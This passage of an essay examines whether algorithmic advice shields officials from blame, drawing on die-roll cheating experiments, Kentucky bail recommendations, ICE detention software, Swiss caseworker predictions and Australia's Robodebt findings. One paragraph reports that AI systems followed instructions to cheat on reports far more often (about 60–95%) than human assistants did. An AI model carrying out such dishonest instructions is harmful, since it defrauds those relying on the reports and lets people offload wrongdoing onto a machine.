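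Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested whether an algorithm's advice makes people more willing to act on prejudice because it gives them a seemingly neutral reason. In the second and third experiments, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one. Citizens of Dutch descent dismissed this teacher more often when she had the Moroccan name (12.3% compared with 8.6%). The gap was no larger with the algorithm (1 percentage point) than with the consultants (nearly 7), and the difference between those gaps could be chance. Civil servants dismissed the teacher less often when she had the Moroccan name (5.0% compared with 8.3%).

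Some experiments on blame suggest that an algorithm's advice makes a biased decision look less biased. If so, these participants did not take advantage of this effect. They had little need to, since the dismissals were imaginary and the survey anonymous. The researchers did not vary how responsible participants would be for the decision, so we can learn more from the results about how people weigh conflicting evidence than about how they avoid blame.

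### Letting a machine do the cheating

People do seem to behave worse when they can get a machine to do something dishonest without ordering it outright. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants from one cent for reporting a one on a die to six cents for reporting a six. When people reported ten rolls themselves, about 95% were honest throughout. Other participants gave instructions to a simple computer program that reported for them:

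- about 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each roll, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6";
- about 50% were honest when they chose examples for the program to learn from;
- about 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The last figure may exaggerate the difference, because anyone who turned the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls, and a second experiment produced almost the same percentages.

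Köbis and colleagues suggest that the dial and the examples let people cheat without seeing themselves as dishonest. This resembles the idea that an AI tool could make an official feel less responsible. However, participants' answers to questions about their moral emotions showed no clear pattern. The experiments show that the way people instruct a machine affects their honesty, but they don't show that feeling less responsible is the reason.

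How people delegate to a machine is only partial evidence of how they approve its recommendations. Someone who sets the dial decides before the machine acts and never has to look at a particular false report, while a referee sees a finished ruling with a claimant's name on it and puts it into effect. The person at the dial also starts the cheating and keeps the money, whereas the referee receives a recommendation that someone else wanted and gains little from it.

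The dial may be more relevant to the referee's superiors than to the referee. A director who would never order staff to deny valid claims might set a tool to "minimize payments" and send its drafts to staff to sign. AI could then lead to more wrongful orders even if officials remained just as willing to refuse them.

Using AI instead of a human assistant did not clearly make people request more cheating. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked humans and AI systems to cheat on die rolls about equally often. In a similar experiment on tax evasion, participants wanted an AI system to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

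### Refusing an instruction

The human assistants in those experiments faced something closer to an order. Köbis and colleagues paid them to follow instructions, some of which told them to cheat as much as possible. The assistants obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat, depending on the task, while the AI systems obeyed roughly 60% to 95%. Many people will evidently give up a little money to avoid acting dishonestly for someone else. But the instructions came from strangers who couldn't fire the assistants, and no AI system had prepared the false report for the assistants to approve.

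Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s put participants under much more pressure. An experimenter told them to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. Milgram argued in *Obedience to Authority* (1974) that people obey because they come to see the authority as responsible for their actions. When he asked participants to divide up the responsibility, those who had refused to continue took about 48% themselves, and those who had obeyed took about 36%. But both groups assigned about 38% to the experimenter, and the obedient participants assigned more to the victim instead. Both groups also answered after the shocks were over, so they may have been excusing what they had already done. Harvey Tilker's 1970 experiment is better evidence that responsibility affects conduct, because he assigned it beforehand. Participants who watched someone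 else give the shocks intervened more when they were fully responsible for the victim's welfare. However, they were bystanders and had no order to refuse.

In these experiments, people followed bad AI advice less when mistakes cost them money. Holding them accountable for accuracy sometimes had the same effect, though not among the professional pilots. People may follow a human adviser's bad advice to avoid having to justify themselves, but no participant clearly did so with an AI system.

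None of the experiments described here gave participants a real chance to refuse a superior's harmful order that an AI system had prepared. The tax experiment could be adapted to do so. A manager who controls participants' pay would order some of them to fill in a false tax return, some to approve one filled in by an AI system, and some to approve one filled in by a colleague. Before deciding whether to obey, participants would say how much blame they expected. If more people approved the AI's return than filled one in themselves, comparing the AI and colleague groups would show whether the AI mattered or whether it was just easier to approve a false return than to fill one in.

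## What officials do when an algorithm advises them, and what follows when it fails

Experiments can measure blame, but their participants don't have to run a courtroom or satisfy a supervisor. Court and agency records show what officials decide when an algorithm advises them, but seldom why. The most informative records come from Kentucky, where bail judges had an algorithm's risk scores before the state told them how to use them.

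### How Kentucky's judges got recommendations

After an arrest, a judge can release the defendant without requiring money or set *money bail*, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes a Kentucky man who couldn't pay bail of $7,500 in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

From March 2011, court officers in Kentucky gave each defendant points for factors such as another pending case (7 points) or a past felony conviction (1 point). A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. An officer then phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points. The judge decided within a few minutes.

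In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk and didn't change how officers calculated the scores. Judges could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The recommendation covered about 90% of defendants, whereas judges had been releasing only 32% of all defendants without money bail.

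Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, analysed about 131,000 of these cases in two ways. The first, *difference-in-differences*, compares the change in decisions for defendants who got the new recommendation with the change for high-risk defendants, who did not. A general rise in leniency that summer should have benefited both groups, but release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points more in the group with the recommendation. Judges had previously released 31% of that group this way, so the increase was about 50%.

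This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. They showed no sign of diverging before the law took effect, but the data cover less than three months of that period. The same law also required police to stop making arrests for many minor offences, which could have changed the mix of defendants, but Albright left those offences out.

The second method, *difference-in-discontinuities*, compares defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points is much like one with 14, but only the first gets the recommendation. The first also gets a milder risk label and is less likely to have a felony conviction. Those two differences also existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the gap in judges' decisions before the law from the gap after it. The table shows how much more often judges released the lower-risk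 defendants at each line, in percentage points.

| Dividing line | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low and moderate risk | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Judges released about 16% of defendants with 14 points without money bail, so an increase of 6.2 points is roughly 40%.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

Many agencies introduce scores and recommendations together. If officials then decide differently, the reason may be new information about the people they are judging rather than concern about blame. Kentucky's judges already had access to the scores, but the law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. Part of the 6.2-point change could therefore come from judges hearing the level for the first time.

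Albright used the line between low and moderate risk to estimate how large that part was. Defendants on both sides of this line got the same recommendation, so only the label could affect them differently. The label produced a gap of 9.9 points when judges had to consider it and 7.9 points when they didn't, which suggests that they had considered it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 / 9.9). At the line between moderate and high risk, then, the law introduced the label in only the other 20% of cases:

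effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − (0.2 × effect of the label)

The label's effect at that line could be from 0 to 8.1 points, since 80% of it can't exceed the earlier gap of 6.5 points. The recommendation by itself therefore raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%.

This range accounts for uncertainty about the label but not for chance, and the estimates from the short period before the law are noisy. The gap between 50% and 30–40% also doesn't show how much the scores contributed, because the 50% covers everyone at low or moderate risk, while the smaller figures cover only *marginal cases*, the defendants near the line.

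Albright's other check is simpler and perhaps more convincing. It uses defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk points, so judges hardly needed an algorithm to see that the risk was low. Judges had released 66% of these defendants without money bail before the law, and the share still rose by about 15 percentage points. The recommendation evidently changed decisions without giving judges any new information about the defendant.

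### Whether blame explains the change

Albright's explanation starts from the fact that only one kind of mistake is visible. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the error. If a judge jails someone who would have behaved well, nobody can prove it. In Albright's model, a judge releases a defendant without money bail when

chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct < chance of detention × cost of detention

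As an example with invented numbers, suppose a released defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, and the judge expects 100 units of blame if it happens. The expected blame from release is then 20 units. If money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, and that outcome would be a burden of 30 units to the judge, the expected burden of money bail is 15 units. This is less than 20, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation to release cuts the blame for misconduct to 70 units, the expected blame from release falls to 14, and the judge releases the defendant.

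Albright contrasts this with a theory in which recommendations matter only because they convey information about risk. If that were true, the law should have had no effect, because judges already had the information. The results are strong evidence against this theory, but they don't establish that blame explains the law's effect. The court records contain nothing about criticism of judges or what judges expected, and several other explanations also predict more lenient decisions.

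Some judges may have followed the recommendation out of duty, because it told them what the legislature wanted and their job is to apply its laws. The result for defendants with no points fits this explanation well. Their risk was already low, so judges had relatively little blame to avoid when releasing them, yet the increase in percentage points was as large as for the whole group.

Following the recommendation may also have saved effort, since a judge deciding by phone in a few minutes might welcome a default answer. However, adding the 15-point increase to the earlier 31% implies that judges still set money bail for roughly half of the defendants for whom the law recommended against it, so saying "flight risk" to override the recommendation evidently took little effort.

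The duty to give a reason could still have influenced judges who were undecided. In the sales-forecast experiment by Aschauer and colleagues, managers made smaller changes to a human expert's forecast when keeping the changes small excused them from writing a short justification. A judge with no good reason for demanding money might similarly have decided against it rather than invent a reason. Albright's data can't separate this effect from the effect of blame, because the recommendations and the duty to justify departures from them were introduced together. A state that introduced recommendations without requiring reasons would provide a better test.

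Some evidence also suggests that the judges' response faded. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, cites an evaluation in which Megan Stevenson found that Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply and then, as bureaucratic support waned, fell just as sharply. If judges had followed the recommendation mainly to protect themselves from blame, they should have kept following it for as long as they could cite it. The decline is easier to explain if they were responding to pressure or encouragement from court administrators.

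Even if Albright is right about blame, the protection may have come from the legislature rather than the algorithm. "Some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature," Albright told McKay. An elected legislature has an authority that a software company lacks. The Nevada referee might get similar protection if state law recommended following the tool, but perhaps much less if only Google did.

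### Judges who use the score as a shield

Esthappan asked 27 judges about their reasons in interviews between July 2022 and July 2023. The judges worked in four large American criminal courts that used risk scores in bail hearings. Many feared releasing someone who would then hurt another person. Judges in one county had a rule named after the local newspaper, and one of them defined it as not wanting to be in the paper tomorrow for a decision made today.

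Some judges said a score helped them with unpopular decisions. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall, admitted that he sometimes used the score to justify a decision the victim opposed. If a victim wanted the defendant in jail, he could answer that a risk assessment guided the court. This is close to the protection that Albright's model assumes.

But the judges cited a score when it supported a politically difficult decision and set it aside when it didn't, often saying "despite" the score before explaining what worried them about the case. Esthappan watched one judge interrupt a lawyer who was asking for release based on a low score. The judge ordered detention because the defendant had carried a gun with an extended magazine.

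According to Esthappan, judges risk a political penalty if they release someone against the score and the person is rearrested or misses court, but not if they are harsher than the score suggests. So among judges who reject an algorithm's advice, only those who are more lenient than it suggests have reason to fear the reaction that Surden described.

Judges can point to a risk score if something goes wrong, but for some of them a frightening event can outweigh that protection. Albright and Esthappan both cite research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges made harsher decisions after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. According to Esthappan, some of these decisions were harsher than the risk scores supported. The judges presumably learned nothing from the arrest about the defendants in front of them, so fear of criticism is a plausible explanation.

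Interviews are limited evidence because judges may not know why they decide as they do, and they may be reluctant to admit that they think about newspaper coverage. Esthappan chose the courts partly for convenience, though the 27 judges were 44% of those assigned to such hearings in those courts. The interviews also can't show whether citing a score reduces blame. In the probation experiment, the public blamed a judge no less for following an algorithm, so Judge Hall may be wrong about the average voter, though he may still be right about a victim in his courtroom.

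### Officers whose supervisors can overrule them

Judges are unusually independent. Officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), who decide whether to detain or release immigrants, answer to supervisors and are more like the officials in the model of refusal. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) studied what happened when ICE changed the software that advised these officers.

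Until June 5, 2017, the software could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. That day, ICE removed the release option and made the software refer two thirds fewer cases to supervisors, so it recommended detention more than nine times out of ten. Hausman compared decisions just before and after the change and found that the share of people released fell from around 10% to around 5%.

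Officers who had been releasing people overrode the new recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to reverse those overrides.

Before the change, the officers rejected well over half of the software's recommendations to release someone, but almost none of its recommendations to detain. If following a recommendation protects officers from blame, they could have released many more people and pointed to the software. Most of the time they chose not to, perhaps because they thought release was the wrong decision or because their superiors preferred detention. In Kentucky, too, judges rejected about half of the recommendations for leniency. Recommendations seem to have had much more influence when they favoured what the organisation already wanted.

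Hausman can't say how much of the drop in releases came from the recommendations, because ICE changed the software's flight-risk scores at the same time. Officers may also have read the change as a message from management. The consequences of defying superiors (S) give an official the same reason to obey such a message whether it comes through software or in a memo.

The supervisors' behaviour points to a gap in the model of refusal, which assumes that refusing prevents the harm. If a supervisor will reverse the decision anyway, an officer who orders release takes a risk without helping the detainee. The officer may still have a reason to refuse if they want to keep their own name off the detention order. But an officer who mainly cares about the detainee's freedom has less reason to object once supervisors start overruling colleagues.

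### When a prediction removes an excuse

An algorithm can also leave an official more exposed to blame. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment at the public employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, where an algorithm predicted how long each newly registered job seeker would stay unemployed. The main sample covers 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014. Each caseworker saw the prediction for a randomly chosen half of their cases.

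The service wanted caseworkers to spend more time on people at risk of long unemployment. Instead, caseworkers who saw the predictions gave extra attention to people with good prospects. If the algorithm predicted 90 days or less of unemployment, caseworkers were more likely to hold a second meeting within a month, and those job seekers found work sooner. The predictions made little difference to people with poor prospects.

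Arni and Körtner explain this by how supervisors judge caseworkers. If someone stays unemployed for a long time, the caseworker can normally say that it was a hard case. A prediction of a quick return to work makes that excuse less believable. In their model, supervisors expect each case to finish within a benchmark based on the prediction. To meet the benchmark, a caseworker needs to put in at least

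effort = 1 − (benchmark / time expected without extra effort)

where effort is the share by which the caseworker shortens the period of unemployment. Suppose the caseworker expects a job seeker to need 120 days, and the benchmark equals the prediction. A prediction of 90 days requires an effort of 0.25, while a prediction of 150 days requires none. At 30 days, the required effort is 0.75, and the caseworker may decide that it is hopeless. The model therefore predicts the most extra effort when the benchmark is strict but within reach. This fits the finding that the response was strongest when both the algorithm and the caseworker expected a short period of unemployment.

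As in Kentucky, nobody measured blame, and the model relies on the assumption that supervisors see the predictions when they judge results. This is plausible because supervisors monitor unemployment figures and discuss them with caseworkers, though usually without written targets. Caseworkers who didn't see a prediction gave no extra meetings to people they expected to find work quickly, which is evidence against the rival explanation that caseworkers like working with people who are easy to place. Another possibility is that when the prediction matched their own favourable view, caseworkers became confident that one more meeting would be enough.

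The predictions were also very poor, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own guesses. If Arni and Körtner are right about blame, caseworkers were protecting themselves from being judged against a nearly useless benchmark.

The difference between Fribourg and Kentucky may come from the type of output officials received. Kentucky's law recommended an action, so a judge who took it could say that the state had advised it. Fribourg's algorithm only predicted a result, so a caseworker could not blame it if that result did not occur. The same difference could arise in Nevada, where a referee could cite a tool's recommendation to deny but would have much more to explain after signing a denial that the tool had marked "70% chance that a court will reverse this denial." A department that wanted officials to resist bad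 orders might therefore prefer software that warns of likely mistakes to software that recommends decisions.

None of these studies asked officials how much blame they expected with and without an algorithm. *Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats’ Preferences for the use of AI* (Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of German and Swiss municipal officials that comes closer. One experiment examines how officials trade fairness and accountability against avoiding blame when they choose how an AI system should work. Another tests whether they see AI as a way to avoid blame. The researchers expect officials to give AI more authority when a decision could have serious consequences and provoke a public backlash, partly because an opaque system makes it harder to tell who decided. This is still a hypothesis, because the survey was still collecting data according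 to their abstract for an April 2026 conference. If it is correct, officials would rely on AI most when a refusal would have the greatest consequences.

### Robodebt and the people held responsible

Officials deciding whether to sign something may also think about what happened to others after an automated system failed. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented example. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* describes it as an unlawful programme that pursued thousands of welfare recipients for debts that many of them did not owe, and links it to a number of suicides.

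Robodebt raised debts automatically using *income averaging*, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly across the year. For example, if someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits, averaging makes it look as if they earned $1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits, and so owe money. No official in the position of the Nevada referee considered a recommendation before each debt went out, so the case can't show whether following an algorithm's advice protects anyone. It does show which people investigators held responsible and for what.

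A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to compel evidence, delivered its final report in July 2023. In a sealed chapter, it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. They were Scott Morrison, who had started the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister, and five senior public servants, Kathryn Campbell, Catherine Halbert, Annette Musolino, Serena Wilson and Mark Withnell. According to Canberra Daily, the commission referred Morrison for knowingly allowing the cabinet to be misled.

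The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate. Robertson (2025), in *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*, summarises the reason it gave in June 2024 as essentially that an investigation would not add value in the public interest. The Commission opened an investigation in April 2025 and published its findings in March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

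The grounds for both findings appear in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026):

- Withnell, a manager at the department that ran the scheme, told officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015 that it would not involve averaging. He knew that averaging would be central to it. The commission was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead the cabinet committee considering the proposal, and accepted that the circumstances might lessen his moral culpability.
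- Wilson misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. She left out legal advice from 2014 and wrongly suggested that the advice had concerned a different proposal.

Neither was prosecuted as a result. The law prevents prosecutors from using the statements the two gave to the anti-corruption investigators, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission thought that without them there would be reasonable doubt about what the two had known or done. The consequence for them was a published finding of serious corruption, nine to eleven years after the events.

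The sealed chapter also recommended investigations by other bodies, including the federal police, heads of departments and the agency that governs the public service. Those investigations have all finished, according to Canberra Daily. An official found not to be corrupt can still be disciplined, because someone can fail badly at the job without being dishonest.

Morrison's case is the closest to that of an approver, although his advisers were human. He took the proposal forward on his department's advice, and the anti-corruption commission concluded that shortcomings in the departments were why he failed to realise the advice was misleading, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reports that Morrison welcomed the conclusion that ministers must be able to rely on the accuracy of their departments'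 advice. But the royal commission had seen his conduct differently, so two official inquiries with much of the same evidence could disagree about how far advice excuses the person who accepts it.

An official who relied on an AI tool might hope to be treated as Morrison was. The comparison is strongest if the tool hid something a careful person could not have found. It is much weaker for the Nevada referee, whose job is to check the draft against the law and the evidence. Investigators could also blame Withnell and Wilson for misleading others, but when a tool is faulty, there may be nobody to accuse except the people who built it, bought it or approved its output.

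### What officials can learn from one scandal

Robodebt doesn't help much in estimating p, the chance that someone traces a harm to a particular official. An estimate would require knowing how many officials worked on the scheme and how many other wrongful decisions never became scandals. People study Robodebt because it was large and provoked a royal commission. An official who judged the risk from such famous cases would probably expect too much blame for an ordinary wrongful decision.

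The formal findings may also understate the blame that followed, because they exclude press criticism, lost friendships and years of waiting for an inquiry to finish. The four people cleared of corruption went through much of this too. The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined all six people, including these four, along with dozens of other witnesses.

The corruption findings suggest that what an official knew can matter more than whether a computer was involved. Withnell and Wilson were faulted for misleading people about the scheme, and using an automated system did not excuse that. This matters for refusal because an official who is considering it already believes that something is wrong, and one who then signs anyway can't honestly claim that the tool was convincing.

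If doubts about what Withnell and Wilson knew prevented a prosecution after two major inquiries, a referee who privately disagreed with a denial might be fairly safe in saying later that the recommendation had seemed reasonable. But if the referee had emailed a manager to say that a batch of denials was unlawful, and then signed them, the email would give investigators the evidence they need. In the model, F (the expected blame for following) would rise, and refusing would look better by comparison. Superiors who wanted signatures would then have a reason to discourage officials from putting their doubts in writing.
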